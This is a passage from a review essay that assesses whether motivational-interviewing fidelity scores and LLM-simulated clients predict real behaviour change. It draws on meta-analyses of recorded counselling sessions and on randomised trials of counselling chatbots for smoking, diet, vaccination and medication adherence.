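The thesis's abstract presents the 54% fall as if it applied to synthetic smokers in general, but the fall for the two groups together was about 30%. A simulated week after the confrontational conversation, both groups also reported more confidence in quitting than they had before it. No real smokers talked to the confrontational chatbot, so nobody knows how their twins should have reacted.

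Another of Mahmood's experiments tested whether a model could tell how much a conversation had changed a real smoker's confidence. The model received the smoker's ratings from before the conversation and the full transcript, and had to estimate the smoker's confidence afterwards. The best model's typical error was about 1.6 points on the 10-point scale. A linear formula using only the smoker's earlier confidence was off by about 1.8 points, so reading the conversation helped very little.

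### Clients who agree too easily

Other researchers have also found simulated clients to be agreeable. *PatientAct* (2026) reports that clients with a full profile in their prompt readily disclose, accept the therapist's reinterpretations and resolve their problems in a single session. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, found that simulated clients often drop their resistance after a few turns, which creates "an illusion of therapeutic progress". They built a client that resists when the counsellor's approach confirms its negative beliefs. This client still cooperated in more than 70% of its turns when the counsellors were general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, partly because those models kept to safe subjects.

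A poor persuader can look effective if the simulated person is too agreeable. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a proposition was true or false. When an ordinary language model played the person to be persuaded, the naive persuader ranked second of the six. In one case, repetition moved the target's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments barely moved it. The naive persuader came last against a different simulator, which stored the target's beliefs as explicit probabilities and updated them by rule.

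Making simulated clients more stubborn won't necessarily make them more realistic. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the original posters, so using a different model as the client may reproduce the same error.

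Another objection is that the simulated client may have learned the theory that MI works. Its training text probably includes MI textbooks and demonstration sessions in which a good reflection leads to change talk, and it might reproduce that pattern even where a real smoker would respond differently. Some developers also write the theory into the simulation. In *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, one model labels the client's latest remark as change talk, sustain talk or neutral and picks the therapist's next technique to match. Evoke-Sim goes further by forcing clients to resist persuasion. A counsellor that follows MI then succeeds, and the theory looks confirmed even though no real person has been persuaded.

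Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that agreeableness is the stronger tendency, at least in GPT-5.2. The profile-only client nearly always committed to change, but it should have resisted MINA if it had thoroughly absorbed MI theory. Mahmood's doppelgängers do fit the theory, since confrontation reduced their change talk without any rule requiring it. But real smokers might respond to confrontation the same way, so this result doesn't show whether the model was imitating people or textbooks.

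### The developers' reply and how to test it

In response to the criticism that simulated clients are too agreeable, Zhu and colleagues offer Evoke-Sim, in which the counsellor must earn each disclosure. They developed its stages with MI experts and consider its rules a fair account of how clients behave. They accept that success in the simulation isn't direct evidence of clinical effectiveness, and that further studies must establish whether it predicts results with people. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) relies less on theory, because its clients learn from real sessions how to move between states of readiness. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) feeds a simulated client the counsellor's lines from existing dialogues and checks whether the client resists at the right moments.

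Despite these improvements, a simulated client can seem realistic and still predict people's behaviour poorly. A language model rated Moore and colleagues' rule-based target about as humanlike as real participants (81 and 80 out of 100) and far more humanlike than an ordinary language model (65). But when Moore and colleagues compared the two simulators' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs, the errors were almost the same (0.143 and 0.145).

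Zhu and colleagues could have begun such a comparison, because they had transcripts of real smokers talking to MIBot, but they did not report how many of those smokers reached the end goal. They used the transcripts to check how often clients invent facts. The real smokers mentioned something outside their profile in 7% of turns, compared with 55% for the profile-only client and 47% for the staged one. The real smokers' rate is biased low because their profiles came from those same transcripts.

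Judging by Mahmood's figures, real smokers may be less agreeable than the profile-only client and less resistant than the staged client. If 59% of a smoker's last ten statements were change talk and the rest sustain talk, the change score would be about 2. With MIBot, the profile-only client averaged 4.9 and the staged client −0.9. The comparison is rough, and the two studies coded the conversations differently.

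A small experiment could show which simulated client better predicts what real smokers say. Researchers would randomly assign smokers to MIBot or MI-Evoke, which can work with people because the program calculates the stage and change score from the client's words. The profile-only client predicts that 94% of smokers will commit to change with MIBot and 100% with MI-Evoke, while the staged client predicts 23% and 99%. The MIBot predictions are far enough apart that 30 smokers per counsellor would show which is closer.

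To test whether the simulation merely builds in the theory, the researchers would need a third group of smokers, who talk to a chatbot that politely but openly argues for quitting. Evoke-Sim's rules imply that hardly any of them will commit to quitting. If they commit as often as the other groups, the rules don't describe real people accurately. The researchers would also need a fourth group who talk to no chatbot, and would have to check months later who had stopped smoking, because a real smoker can commit to quitting just to end an awkward conversation and then keep smoking.

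## Whether counsellors' scores predict what their clients do

Recorded sessions with human counsellors allow a better test than role-play or simulation because the clients had real habits and researchers checked on them weeks or months later. Treating a high score as a sign of persuasive power depends partly on two claims, that counsellors who follow MI closely draw out more change talk and that clients who produce more change talk go on to change. The recordings provide evidence on both.

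### What 36 studies of recorded sessions found

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Most studies dealt with alcohol or other drugs, and in three quarters of the groups the clients had not sought treatment. The original researchers supplied data for 34 of the studies, so the results depend less than usual on what they chose to publish.

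The table gives the main correlations. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. MI-consistent remarks include open questions, reflections and affirmations. Risk behaviour means drinking, drug use or another habit at follow-up, so a negative correlation with it is favourable.

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of MI-consistent remarks and amount of change talk | 0.55 |
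| Number of MI-consistent remarks and amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Share of remarks that are MI-consistent and share of change talk | 0.11 |
| Share of reflections that are complex and share of change talk | 0.05 |
| Reflections per question and share of change talk | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Amount of change talk and later risk behaviour | about 0 (not significant) |
| Amount of sustain talk and later risk behaviour | 0.19 |
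| Share of change talk and later risk behaviour | −0.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy and later risk behaviour | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Counsellor's "MI spirit" and later risk behaviour | −0.04 (not significant) |

Clients of the same counsellors also produced more sustain talk, so the first figure is weaker support for the method than it looks. Session length explains part of this. A counsellor who spends an hour with the woman who skips her blood pressure tablets will make more reflections, and hear more reasons for and against taking them, than one who has 15 minutes. Magill and colleagues accept this but think that MI also brings out both sides of a client's ambivalence. They point to studies that followed sessions remark by remark, in which the odds of change talk after an MI-consistent remark were higher than the odds of sustain talk.

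The correlation falls to 0.11 when shares are used, which are a fairer measure because they don't grow with the length of the session. It is lower still for complex reflections and for the ratio of reflections to questions. Moyers and colleagues kept the MITI's old thresholds for these two measures because they judged the evidence good enough. The language models in Jha and colleagues' clinical transcripts outscored the psychiatrist by wide margins on the same two measures.

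Another pooled analysis, *A multivariate meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process and outcome*, covered 19 studies and probably included many of the same clients. According to the summary in *Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use*, counsellors' skills and their global ratings were both associated with more change talk and more sustain talk, and sustain talk was associated with worse outcomes.

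The link between what clients say and what they later do is also weak. The amount of change talk did not predict clients' later behaviour, and change talk as a share of their motivational statements explained only about 2.6% of the variation in it. Sustain talk was a more reliable predictor, but this would be expected even if counselling had no effect, because people who are determined to keep drinking tend both to say so and to do it.

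Particular kinds of client statement might predict outcomes better than the total. Paul Amrhein's early study of 84 drug users found that strong commitment late in a session was associated with success a year later. *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley, 2019) pooled 13 studies of addictive behaviour and found that commitment did not predict outcomes, but reasons did, both as sustain talk and as a share. However, Amrhein measured the strength of commitments, whereas a count treats "I suppose I'll try" and "I swear I will" alike.

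The result for empathy is surprising given how MI began. Among Miller's nine counsellors, empathy explained two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking at six months, a correlation of about 0.8. But those counsellors seem to have differed a good deal in empathy, while the ones in the meta-analysis had trained for clinical trials under close supervision and averaged 4.3 out of 5. Magill and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the relational hypothesis in ordinary clinics, where some counsellors are poor listeners.

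The largest body of evidence on whether MI scores predict clients' behaviour does not cover Cultivating Change Talk or Softening Sustain Talk, the two ratings that make up the MITI's technical score. These ratings are the part of the instrument most likely to measure steering.

### Multiplying the two links

To estimate how much of the outcome passes along this route, one can multiply the correlations for its two links:

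0.11 × (−0.16) = −0.0176, or about −0.018

A counsellor whose share of MI-consistent remarks was one standard deviation above average would lower clients' risk behaviour by about 0.018 standard deviations through this route. For drinkers whose weekly consumption has a standard deviation of ten drinks, that is less than a fifth of a drink a week.

The true figure could well be larger. Counsellors in trials resemble one another, and a narrow range of skill weakens any correlation with skill. The usual correction is:

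corrected r = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here u is the spread of skill in ordinary practice divided by the spread in the trials. If u were 2, the first correlation would rise from 0.11 to about 0.22, and the product would become −0.035. Coding errors also weaken correlations. If the measures of skill, talk and behaviour each had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for unreliability alone would bring the product to about −0.05, and making both corrections would bring it to about −0.09. These values for spread and reliability are fairly generous guesses.

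The estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The two correlations come from partly different groups of clients, so multiplying them assumes that the clients whose talk responds to skill are also the ones whose talk predicts behaviour. Also, no one randomly assigned clients to more or less skilful sessions. A counsellor may reflect more when a client is reluctant, which would hide a real benefit of skill. A counsellor may also find it easier to follow the method with a client who has already decided to change, which would exaggerate the benefit. If change talk only signals a decision made outside the session, the −0.16 isn't an effect of talk.

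The product also leaves out every other way a counsellor might influence a client, such as helping with a plan or earning enough trust for the client to come back. Magill and colleagues concluded from their small correlations that "more must be happening in the MI therapy room" than the theory describes. This is a reason not to read −0.018 as a skilled counsellor's total influence, and a reason to doubt that an instrument built around the theory captures most of what matters.

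### Pill bottles and vegetables

Some studies avoid the problem of separate samples by measuring counsellors' remarks, clients' speech and clients' later behaviour in the same sample. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* is the closest to the example of the woman and her tablets. The researchers coded one MI session for each of 62 patients, whose pill bottles had electronic caps that recorded every opening. Sessions with more MI-consistent remarks from the counsellor had more change talk and more sustain talk, but a lower share of change talk (a rank correlation of −0.29). After adjusting for adherence in the week before the session, none of the counsellor or client measures predicted whether patients took their drugs on time in the week after it.

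There was little improvement to predict, however. The typical patient was already taking 86% of doses on time, and the average went from 76% before the session to 74% after it. Two earlier studies, of diet and of drinking, found that change talk linked counsellors' skill to behaviour, and in both the behaviour changed a lot. Another study, of 47 people with HIV, found better adherence where counsellors affirmed more and had a higher ratio of reflections to questions. It didn't account for patients' earlier adherence, though, and counsellors have more to affirm when patients already take their tablets.

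A larger Dutch study tests only whether counsellors' scores predict behaviour, because it did not code what clients said. Mesters, van Keulen and colleagues (2022), in *Intervention Fidelity of Telephone Motivational Interviewing On Physical Activity, Fruit Intake*, studied adults aged 45 to 70 who received four telephone sessions, two about exercise and two about fruit and vegetables. The counsellors were 16 students with 18 hours of training. The researchers sampled 409 recordings at random and could code 336 of them, from 232 participants, with version 3.0 of the MITI. They compared the scores with changes that participants reported 47 weeks after the study began.

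Participants made slightly more progress on exercise and fruit intake when a higher percentage of their counsellor's responses were MI-adherent. A difference of one standard deviation in that percentage was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more progress on exercise and 0.16 on fruit. But participants made less progress on vegetable intake when their counsellor had a higher global rating for "spirit", the average of evocation, collaboration and support for autonomy. Each extra point was associated with 35 grams a day less progress, compared with an average increase of only 19 grams.

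Chance could explain the exercise and fruit results more easily than the vegetable result. With seven fidelity measures and three behaviours, about one of the 21 possible associations should be significant at the 5% level by chance. Mesters and colleagues warn against relying on results that are significant at 5% but not at 1%. The exercise and fruit results fall in that range, while the vegetable result was significant at 0.1%.

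The researchers suggest that counsellors who showed more of the MI spirit spent their 20 minutes exploring how clients felt and never reached a plan for vegetables, which came up after fruit. Plain advice may also help more with vegetables, because people eat them in mixed dishes and find portions hard to judge. But at least 128 participants had only one coded call, and that call could have been about exercise, with a different counsellor from the one who discussed vegetables. Higher ratings for direction were also associated with more exercise, but the researchers dropped that rating because their coders did not agree on it closely enough.

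### What MI achieves on average

Randomised trials instead test whether people who receive MI change more than people who don't, which is the comparison that the definition of persuasive capacity requires. The evidence varies by behaviour.

For medication, *Systematic and Meta-Analyses of Research on Motivational Interviewing* (2026), a bibliography that takes additions through William Miller, lists two pooled estimates. Palacio and colleagues combined 17 trials, ten of them about HIV drugs, and Zomahoun and colleagues combined 16 in adults with chronic diseases. The main reviews for smoking and for substance use come from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. *Does motivational interviewing help people to quit smoking?* (2019) includes 37 trials, and *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) includes 93. In the table,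 "SD" means the effect is the difference between group averages, in standard deviations.

| Behaviour | Compared with | Effect of MI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking medication (Palacio) | Control groups | 17% more likely | 5% to 31% more likely |
| Taking medication (Zomahoun) | Control groups | 0.12 SD better | 0.05 to 0.20 better |
| Quitting smoking | No treatment | 16% less likely | 37% less to 12% more likely |
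| Quitting smoking | Other help with quitting | 24% more likely | 9% less to 69% more likely |
| Alcohol and drugs, short term | No intervention | 0.20 SD better | 0.12 to 0.28 better |
| Alcohol and drugs, short term | Usual treatment | 0.07 SD better | 0.03 worse to 0.17 better |
| Alcohol and drugs, short term | Another active treatment | 0.05 SD better | 0.03 worse to 0.13 better |

If 50 in 100 patients would take their medication properly without MI, Palacio's figure implies that 58 or 59 would do so with it. That estimate may be too high. For trials that measured adherence on a continuous scale, Palacio and colleagues found an effect of 0.70 standard deviations, almost six times Zomahoun's estimate, and the results of those trials varied a good deal. Papus and colleagues reviewed 54 trials and found that adherence improved significantly in 23.

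It is not yet clear whether MI helps people stop smoking, although researchers test MI chatbots on smokers. For alcohol and drug use, MI seems to work better than no intervention at first, but the effect shrank from 0.48 standard deviations straight after treatment to 0.12 at the longest follow-up, where it was no longer significant. Cochrane's reviewers had moderate to no confidence in these results. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 97 trials and found that programmes containing MI increased physical activity, but they saw no difference in the trials that could isolate MI from the rest of the programme.

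### How a method can work while its scores predict little

A trial compares people who received MI with people who didn't, whereas a fidelity study compares clients who all received it from counsellors of somewhat different skill. Fidelity scores may therefore fail to predict what clients do even if MI works, just as the dose of an effective drug won't predict who recovers if every patient takes between 95 and 105 milligrams.

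The average effects also limit what any score could predict. With two groups of equal size, a difference of d standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

This gives 0.06 for Zomahoun's 0.12 and 0.10 for the 0.20 in substance use. So even knowing exactly who had received MI would barely predict what people did. Differences in skill among counsellors who all practise MI would normally predict less. The −0.018 looks less negligible next to 0.06 than next to 1, but it isn't directly comparable with 0.06, because it describes differences between MI sessions rather than the difference between receiving MI and not receiving it.

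Whether the woman takes her tablets depends mostly on what happens outside the session. She may stop being dizzy, her daughter may move in, or the pharmacy may run out. Such events add variation that no counsellor's score can explain, but they needn't bias a randomised trial because they occur in both groups.

MI may instead work through something that the scores don't measure or that nearly all counsellors provide, such as an hour of friendly attention. MI's small advantage over other active treatments is consistent with this. To find out, researchers have to test the method's components separately.

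### Experiments that remove the steering

In a dismantling experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a full treatment or to a version without one of its supposed active ingredients. *Dismantling Motivational Interviewing* (Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues, 2017) reports one such experiment with 139 problem drinkers who wanted treatment. One group received four sessions of MI over eight weeks, and a second received "spirit-only" MI, in which therapists kept the warm, collaborative style but left out the techniques for directing clients towards change. A third group had no therapy. By week eight, all three groups had cut their drinking by the same amount. Participants' initial motivation generally made no difference to which condition worked best for them. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol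 use*, the third group received brief advice, and an earlier, smaller study by the same researchers had also found no benefit of MI over brief advice.

If steering were powerful, the full version should have produced better results. But with about 46 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and MI's usual advantage is 0.2 or less. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would have required nearly 400 people per group. The drinkers had also sought treatment, so many may have decided to cut down before they met a therapist.

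In *Core Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing*, DiBlasi, Tafrate and Kassinove randomly assigned 72 students who were prone to anger to one session of full MI, spirit-only MI or education about anger, then asked them to use an online breathing exercise every day for a week. Students in both MI groups produced more change talk than those in the education group, but they did not start the exercise more often. With only 24 students per group, the study could have missed a modest effect on behaviour.

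Independent raters of those sessions gave full and spirit-only MI similar scores for empathy, acceptance, collaboration, support for autonomy and even direction, although spirit-only MI was meant to leave out steering. Either the experimenter kept steering unintentionally, as Carl Rogers apparently did, or the ratings were too coarse to detect its absence. DiBlasi and colleagues conclude that the relational and technical parts of MI are hard to separate.

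### Scores as a minimum standard

Defenders of MI can accept most of these results and still value fidelity scores as a check on whether MI took place, much as a blood test in a drug trial checks whether patients took the drug. Such a check doesn't have to predict who recovers. *Systematic and Meta-Analyses of Research on Motivational Interviewing* reports that many trials documented fidelity poorly or not at all, and that what they called MI varied widely in content and quality. If some of those counsellors were just giving advice, the average effects understate what good MI can do. Cochrane's reviewers likewise want future reviews to include only trials in which the counselling was actually MI.

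Some comparisons between trials support this. Zomahoun and colleagues found larger effects on medication-taking where counsellors received coaching during the trial. In some of Palacio and colleagues' analyses, effects were also larger where researchers assessed fidelity or gave counsellors feedback on it. But trials with the money for coaching may be better run in other ways. In 2023, Beck and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of a short form of MI for medical consultations and found that effects were no larger in studies that followed a standard set of recommendations on fidelity. Those recommendations cover how researchers plan, train for and check a treatment, so following them is only a rough guide to how well counsellors practised it. An older review of 72 trials, which Miller co-wrote, found larger effects where counsellors did not follow a manual.

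Nobody has established where the minimum lies, either. The MITI's thresholds rest on expert opinion, and the Dutch students' clients improved even though the students missed several of the thresholds for beginners. The best way to find the minimum would be to vary counsellors' skill by random assignment and follow their clients. A 2018 review by Keeley and colleagues describes a trial like this, in which researchers trained primary care clinicians to use MI with depressed patients. The patients' symptoms improved, and the clinicians' language and the patients' change talk appeared to account for some of the benefit. This is better evidence for the technical hypothesis than any correlation among trained counsellors, because the training widened the range of skill. But even if there is a minimum, a counsellor with a technical score of 4.8 may be no more persuasive than one with a score of 4.2.

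## Trials of counselling chatbots with real people

Researchers have rarely assigned clients at random to better or worse human counselling, but chatbots make this much easier. Researchers can build two versions that differ in style, assign people to them at random and see what they do later. A few teams have compared styles this way, but they measured what people said they intended to do, not what they did later.

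### MIBot and its 106 smokers

Ali and colleagues built MIBot, a chatbot for smokers who are ambivalent about quitting. It runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a single long prompt. Engineers and MI clinicians read its practice conversations and revised the prompt until they were satisfied. Early versions talked too much and brought up smoking too quickly. A second copy of GPT-4o checks each reply and makes MIBot rewrite any that might do harm, for instance by suggesting a cigarette.

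The team used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 159 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. They kept 106, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. A few were fairly confident but saw little need to. Each smoker had one conversation with MIBot, typically lasting 19 minutes, and rated three things from 0 to 10.

| Average rating | Before | Straight after | One week later | Change over the week |
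|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |

About 60% of the smokers were more confident a week later, 28% had not changed and the rest were less confident. Ali and colleagues made confidence their main measure because earlier research had found it predicts quitting better than the other two ratings. But readiness, the rating closest to the decision MIBot was meant to bring about, hardly changed. The team also asked about attempts to quit, but left the answers out of the main results.

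MIBot's fidelity was very high. AutoMISC, which agrees with human coders moderately to substantially, classed 98% of MIBot's utterances as consistent with MI, compared with 92% for a public set of good counselling demonstrations and 48% for a set of poor ones. However, the smokers gave MIBot an average of 42 out of 50 on a questionnaire that patients use to rate a clinician's empathy, while nurses in another study averaged 46. Nearly half of the nurses' patients gave a perfect score, compared with 11% of the smokers. MIBot did poorly on showing interest in the "whole person" and on helping to make a plan.

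### Why the gain in confidence doesn't measure influence

The study had no group of smokers who did not talk to MIBot, so it can't measure persuasive capacity. Some of the 1.7 points would probably have appeared anyway, because the team had picked people for their low confidence. Ratings vary from one day to the next, and people selected on a low rating tend to give a higher one next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its expected size is:

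drift = (1 − r) × (average of everyone screened − average of those selected)

Here r is the correlation between a person's ratings on the two occasions. The 53 smokers whom the team excluded for being too confident must have given ratings between 6 and 10, so the average for all 159 was between 3.9 and 5.2. Drift would account for 0.3 to 0.7 of the 1.7 points if r is 0.7, and for 0.5 to 1.2 if r is 0.5. Selection probably explains part of the gain, but not all of it.

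Nearly the whole gain was present as soon as the conversation ended, so events during the following week are unlikely to have caused it. A wish to please is a more plausible explanation, since smokers who had just spent 19 minutes with an encouraging chatbot could guess which answer its makers hoped for. They received £5.50 for the session and £1 for the later survey, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given whatever answers they thought would get them paid.

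Even if MIBot raised confidence, the study can't show that following MI was the reason. To test that, one would compare smokers who got more faithful counselling with those who got less, but MIBot's adherence varied little between conversations. The standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points, or about two of the roughly 58 utterances MIBot made per conversation in the ten hand-coded transcripts. Some of that variation is coding error.

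A range this narrow makes almost any relationship hard to detect. Among human counsellors, the share of MI-consistent remarks correlated at 0.11 with clients' share of change talk. If those counsellors varied as much as the good demonstrations did (a standard deviation of 9.8 points), the same relationship would shrink to about 0.04 among MIBot's conversations, and researchers would need nearly 5,000 smokers to detect it reliably.

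Ali and colleagues regard the smokers' change talk as perhaps the most important sign that MIBot works. Change talk made up 59% of the smokers' motivational statements, slightly more than in the good demonstrations. This share varied widely between smokers, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points, but the counselling hardly varied, so most of the differences in how the smokers talked must have come from the smokers themselves. The team plans a randomised trial comparing one session with MIBot to a simpler digital programme.

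### An MI chatbot against a confrontational one

*Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (2024), from Tilburg University in the Netherlands, comes closest to directly testing whether style matters. He, Basar and colleagues randomly assigned student smokers to one of two chatbots, both called Roby, which picked their replies from a set the researchers had written in advance. The MI version asked open questions, reflected the answers and asked permission before giving facts. The confrontational version gave facts and advice without asking, and challenged excuses such as smoking only on social occasions. Both versions covered the same topics in two sessions of five to ten minutes each.

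Of 287 eligible students, 229 finished and were included in the analysis, 112 with the MI version and 117 with the other. The two groups' ratings of how closely the chatbot followed MI differed by 0.91 standard deviations, so the students noticed the difference in style. The table gives their average ratings at the end, with effect sizes calculated from the published averages.

| Outcome | MI | Confrontational | Difference in standard deviations |
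|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to quit (0 to 10) | 6.26 | 5.91 | 0.12 |
| Confidence in resisting cigarettes (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 2.82 | −0.09 |
| Engagement (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.14 | 0.35 |
| Working relationship (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.22 | 0.51 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.41 | 0.56 |
| Perceived empathy (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.94 | 0.64 |

The students liked the MI version considerably more and felt better understood by it, but they were hardly any more inclined to quit. This fits poorly with the relational hypothesis, under which feeling understood should itself promote change. Intention to quit rose during the experiment even among students whom the chatbot had confronted, which shows why MIBot's results need a control group.

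He and colleagues found a hint of an advantage for MI in an unplanned analysis of change over time. Between the end of the first session and the end of the second, intention to quit rose by 0.55 points with the MI version and 0.22 with the confrontational one. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is only a third of a point on an eleven-point ladder.

The study could have missed a larger effect, since the plausible range for the final difference in intention runs from about 0.4 points in favour of confrontation to 1.1 in favour of MI. The confrontation was rather gentle, and one student who received it called the chatbot "really friendly and understanding". The students averaged five cigarettes a day and were barely dependent on nicotine, so heavier smokers might react differently. The researchers did not check whether any of the students quit.

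An earlier experiment by He's group, *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, compared an MI chatbot with a neutral one and found no significant difference on any outcome. Karve and colleagues nevertheless list it among the three studies in their review with significant changes in behaviour, and say it increased participants' intention to quit. The experiment did not find that increase, and an intention to quit is not a change in behaviour. Neither of the other two studies was a randomised trial, and one had 11 participants.

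The limited results with language models point the same way. In *You tell me*, Meyer and Elsweiler (2024) released conversations between users and two GPT-4 chatbots, only one of them instructed to use MI. In a preregistered randomised trial, *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support* (2025), they found that short conversations with such chatbots made people readier to change. The advantage they attribute to MI in particular is a reduction in potential harms. Outcomes also differed between users who cooperated, users who reflected and users who arrived already well informed.

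### A vaccine assistant with MI dialogues

*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025) describes a trial in Hong Kong that followed people for much longer. The researchers randomly assigned 177 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines to two groups. One group of 91 was assigned an online course of five weekly modules, each about an hour long and followed by a conversation with a chatbot named Auricle. Auricle's dialogues used a fixed logic based on MI. The other 86 received weekly messages with links to government websites and took the same quizzes.

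The main outcome was vaccine hesitancy, scored from 10 to 50. After the course, the two groups differed by 0.7 points, which was not significant, and they were no further apart three or six months later. Some secondary outcomes initially favoured the assistant. Readiness to be vaccinated, scored from 0 to 10, averaged 4.5 with the assistant and 3.1 without it, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. Trust in the government's vaccine information was 0.54 standard deviations higher with the assistant. Both differences were barely significant, and neither was significant at three or six months. The gap in readiness fell to 0.8 points at three months and 0.2 at six.

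Even the early gains can't be credited to MI. The assistant group got up to five hours of teaching as well as the chatbot, and one module was about the government's efforts during the pandemic, which could by itself explain the rise in trust. The researchers use "intervention fidelity" to mean whether participants completed the modules, and they did not code Auricle's conversations for MI. They also removed what they call "the 30% top outliers of the outcomes", an unusually large share of the data to discard. They did not use vaccination itself as an outcome, which would have been difficult because 78% of participants had already had three doses.

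The trial also allows a rare comparison of what people told a chatbot with what they told researchers. Auricle asked its users how ready they were for vaccination, again from 0 to 10, and their average rose from 6.0 to 7.5 over the five weeks. In the researchers' questionnaires, the same group's average rose from 2.7 to 4.5. Differences in wording and timing may explain some of the gap, and people who dropped out stopped giving Auricle ratings. But people may also give a persuasive chatbot the answers they think it is designed to elicit. If so, an auditor who relied on statements made during the conversation would overestimate how much the chatbot had persuaded anyone.

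### Dietary intentions with and without counselling prompts

In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the same language model and coded both sides of each conversation. They recruited 26 people who meant to improve their diet within six months but not in the next 30 days. Each person had two conversations of about ten minutes, on different dietary problems. One was with Meta's Llama 3 8B under a plain prompt, and the other with CounselLLM, the same model given a counsellor's persona, information about MI and diet, and examples from real sessions. In such designs, half the group normally starts with each version so that the order favours neither.

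The prompts changed the model's behaviour a great deal. Over all the conversations, CounselLLM made 124 affirmations and the plain version made 23. In the last third of the conversations, the coders found 19 statements of commitment and no sustain talk from participants when they spoke with CounselLLM, compared with 20 instances of sustain talk when they spoke with the plain version.

Participants then rated how likely they were to change their diet immediately. Their intentions rose after both conversations, but significantly more after CounselLLM. The difference between the two increases accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Participants' knowledge of healthy eating and views of its risks and benefits did not change. These results fit the technical hypothesis better than any result from the smoking experiments, because the version with more MI produced more change talk and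 a larger rise in intention in the same people.

It is still hard to attribute CounselLLM's better results to MI. Participants complained that the plain version wrote long, technical paragraphs and lost track of the conversation, so CounselLLM may have done better partly because it was easier to talk to. It was also prompted to make people think about the consequences of eating badly. One participant found it uncomfortable when CounselLLM asked how a "sugar addiction" fitted with the person they wanted to be, but said the question pushed them to take the problem more seriously. This kind of question is closer to confrontation than most MI. The researchers also watched every conversation through a shared screen, which may have encouraged participants to sound committed. The study measured intentions immediately after the conversations and did not record what participants went on to eat.

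A longer trial suggests that promising early results may not carry over to everyday use. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports that adding two language-model features to a rule-based nutrition chatbot did little good over seven weeks with 81 users. One feature reworded the chatbot's messages to make them less repetitive, and the other gave nutritional counselling.

### Medication and chronic disease

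Chatbots that help people take their medication have been tested in larger trials with better measures of behaviour. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials in patients with heart disease, high blood pressure, diabetes, cancer or a previous stroke. Adherence was 0.69 standard deviations higher with a chatbot than with standard care, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.22. If this estimate were reliable, the effect would be several times that of MI delivered by people.

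The trials disagree too much for their average to mean much. In the largest, Ho and colleagues sent chatbot messages to patients with cardiovascular conditions who were at least a week late in refilling a prescription. Pharmacy records showed that, over a year, these patients had medication for 63.0% of days, compared with 60.6% for patients under standard care. The difference, about 0.07 standard deviations, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trial had 4,640 patients, more than four times as many as the other five together. But when results vary this much, the usual method of pooling gives all but the smallest trials similar weight, so Ho's trial influenced the average little more than a trial of statins with 182 patients did.

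A Pakistani trial of 439 people with high blood pressure was at the other extreme. By pill count, 83 of the 220 patients with a WhatsApp chatbot (38%) took their medication properly, compared with 2 of the 219 without it (1%). Chen and colleagues cite normal rates of 27% to 40% for this condition, so the comparison group's rate was unusually low. The patients with the chatbot could also message a doctor at any hour.

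An auditor can learn little about persuasion from these trials. Every chatbot in the review sent reminders, which help people who mean to take their tablets but forget. If the woman skips hers because they make her dizzy, a breakfast-time reminder gives her no reason to change her mind. Some of the chatbots also taught or coached patients, but the review describes none of them as delivering MI. The trials measured behaviour, and the review lists no fidelity scores. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) did check fidelity in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, but this was a pilot study of 23 smokers who all had access to the chatbot.

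*Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run under ordinary clinical conditions, in which patients' habits improved and the effects lasted for nine months. This is the best sign so far that an MI chatbot can do more than briefly raise intentions. But because the trial compared people who had the chatbot with people who didn't, it shows only that the whole programme worked, not whether a chatbot with a higher MI score would have changed habits more.

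### A trial of 440 smokers

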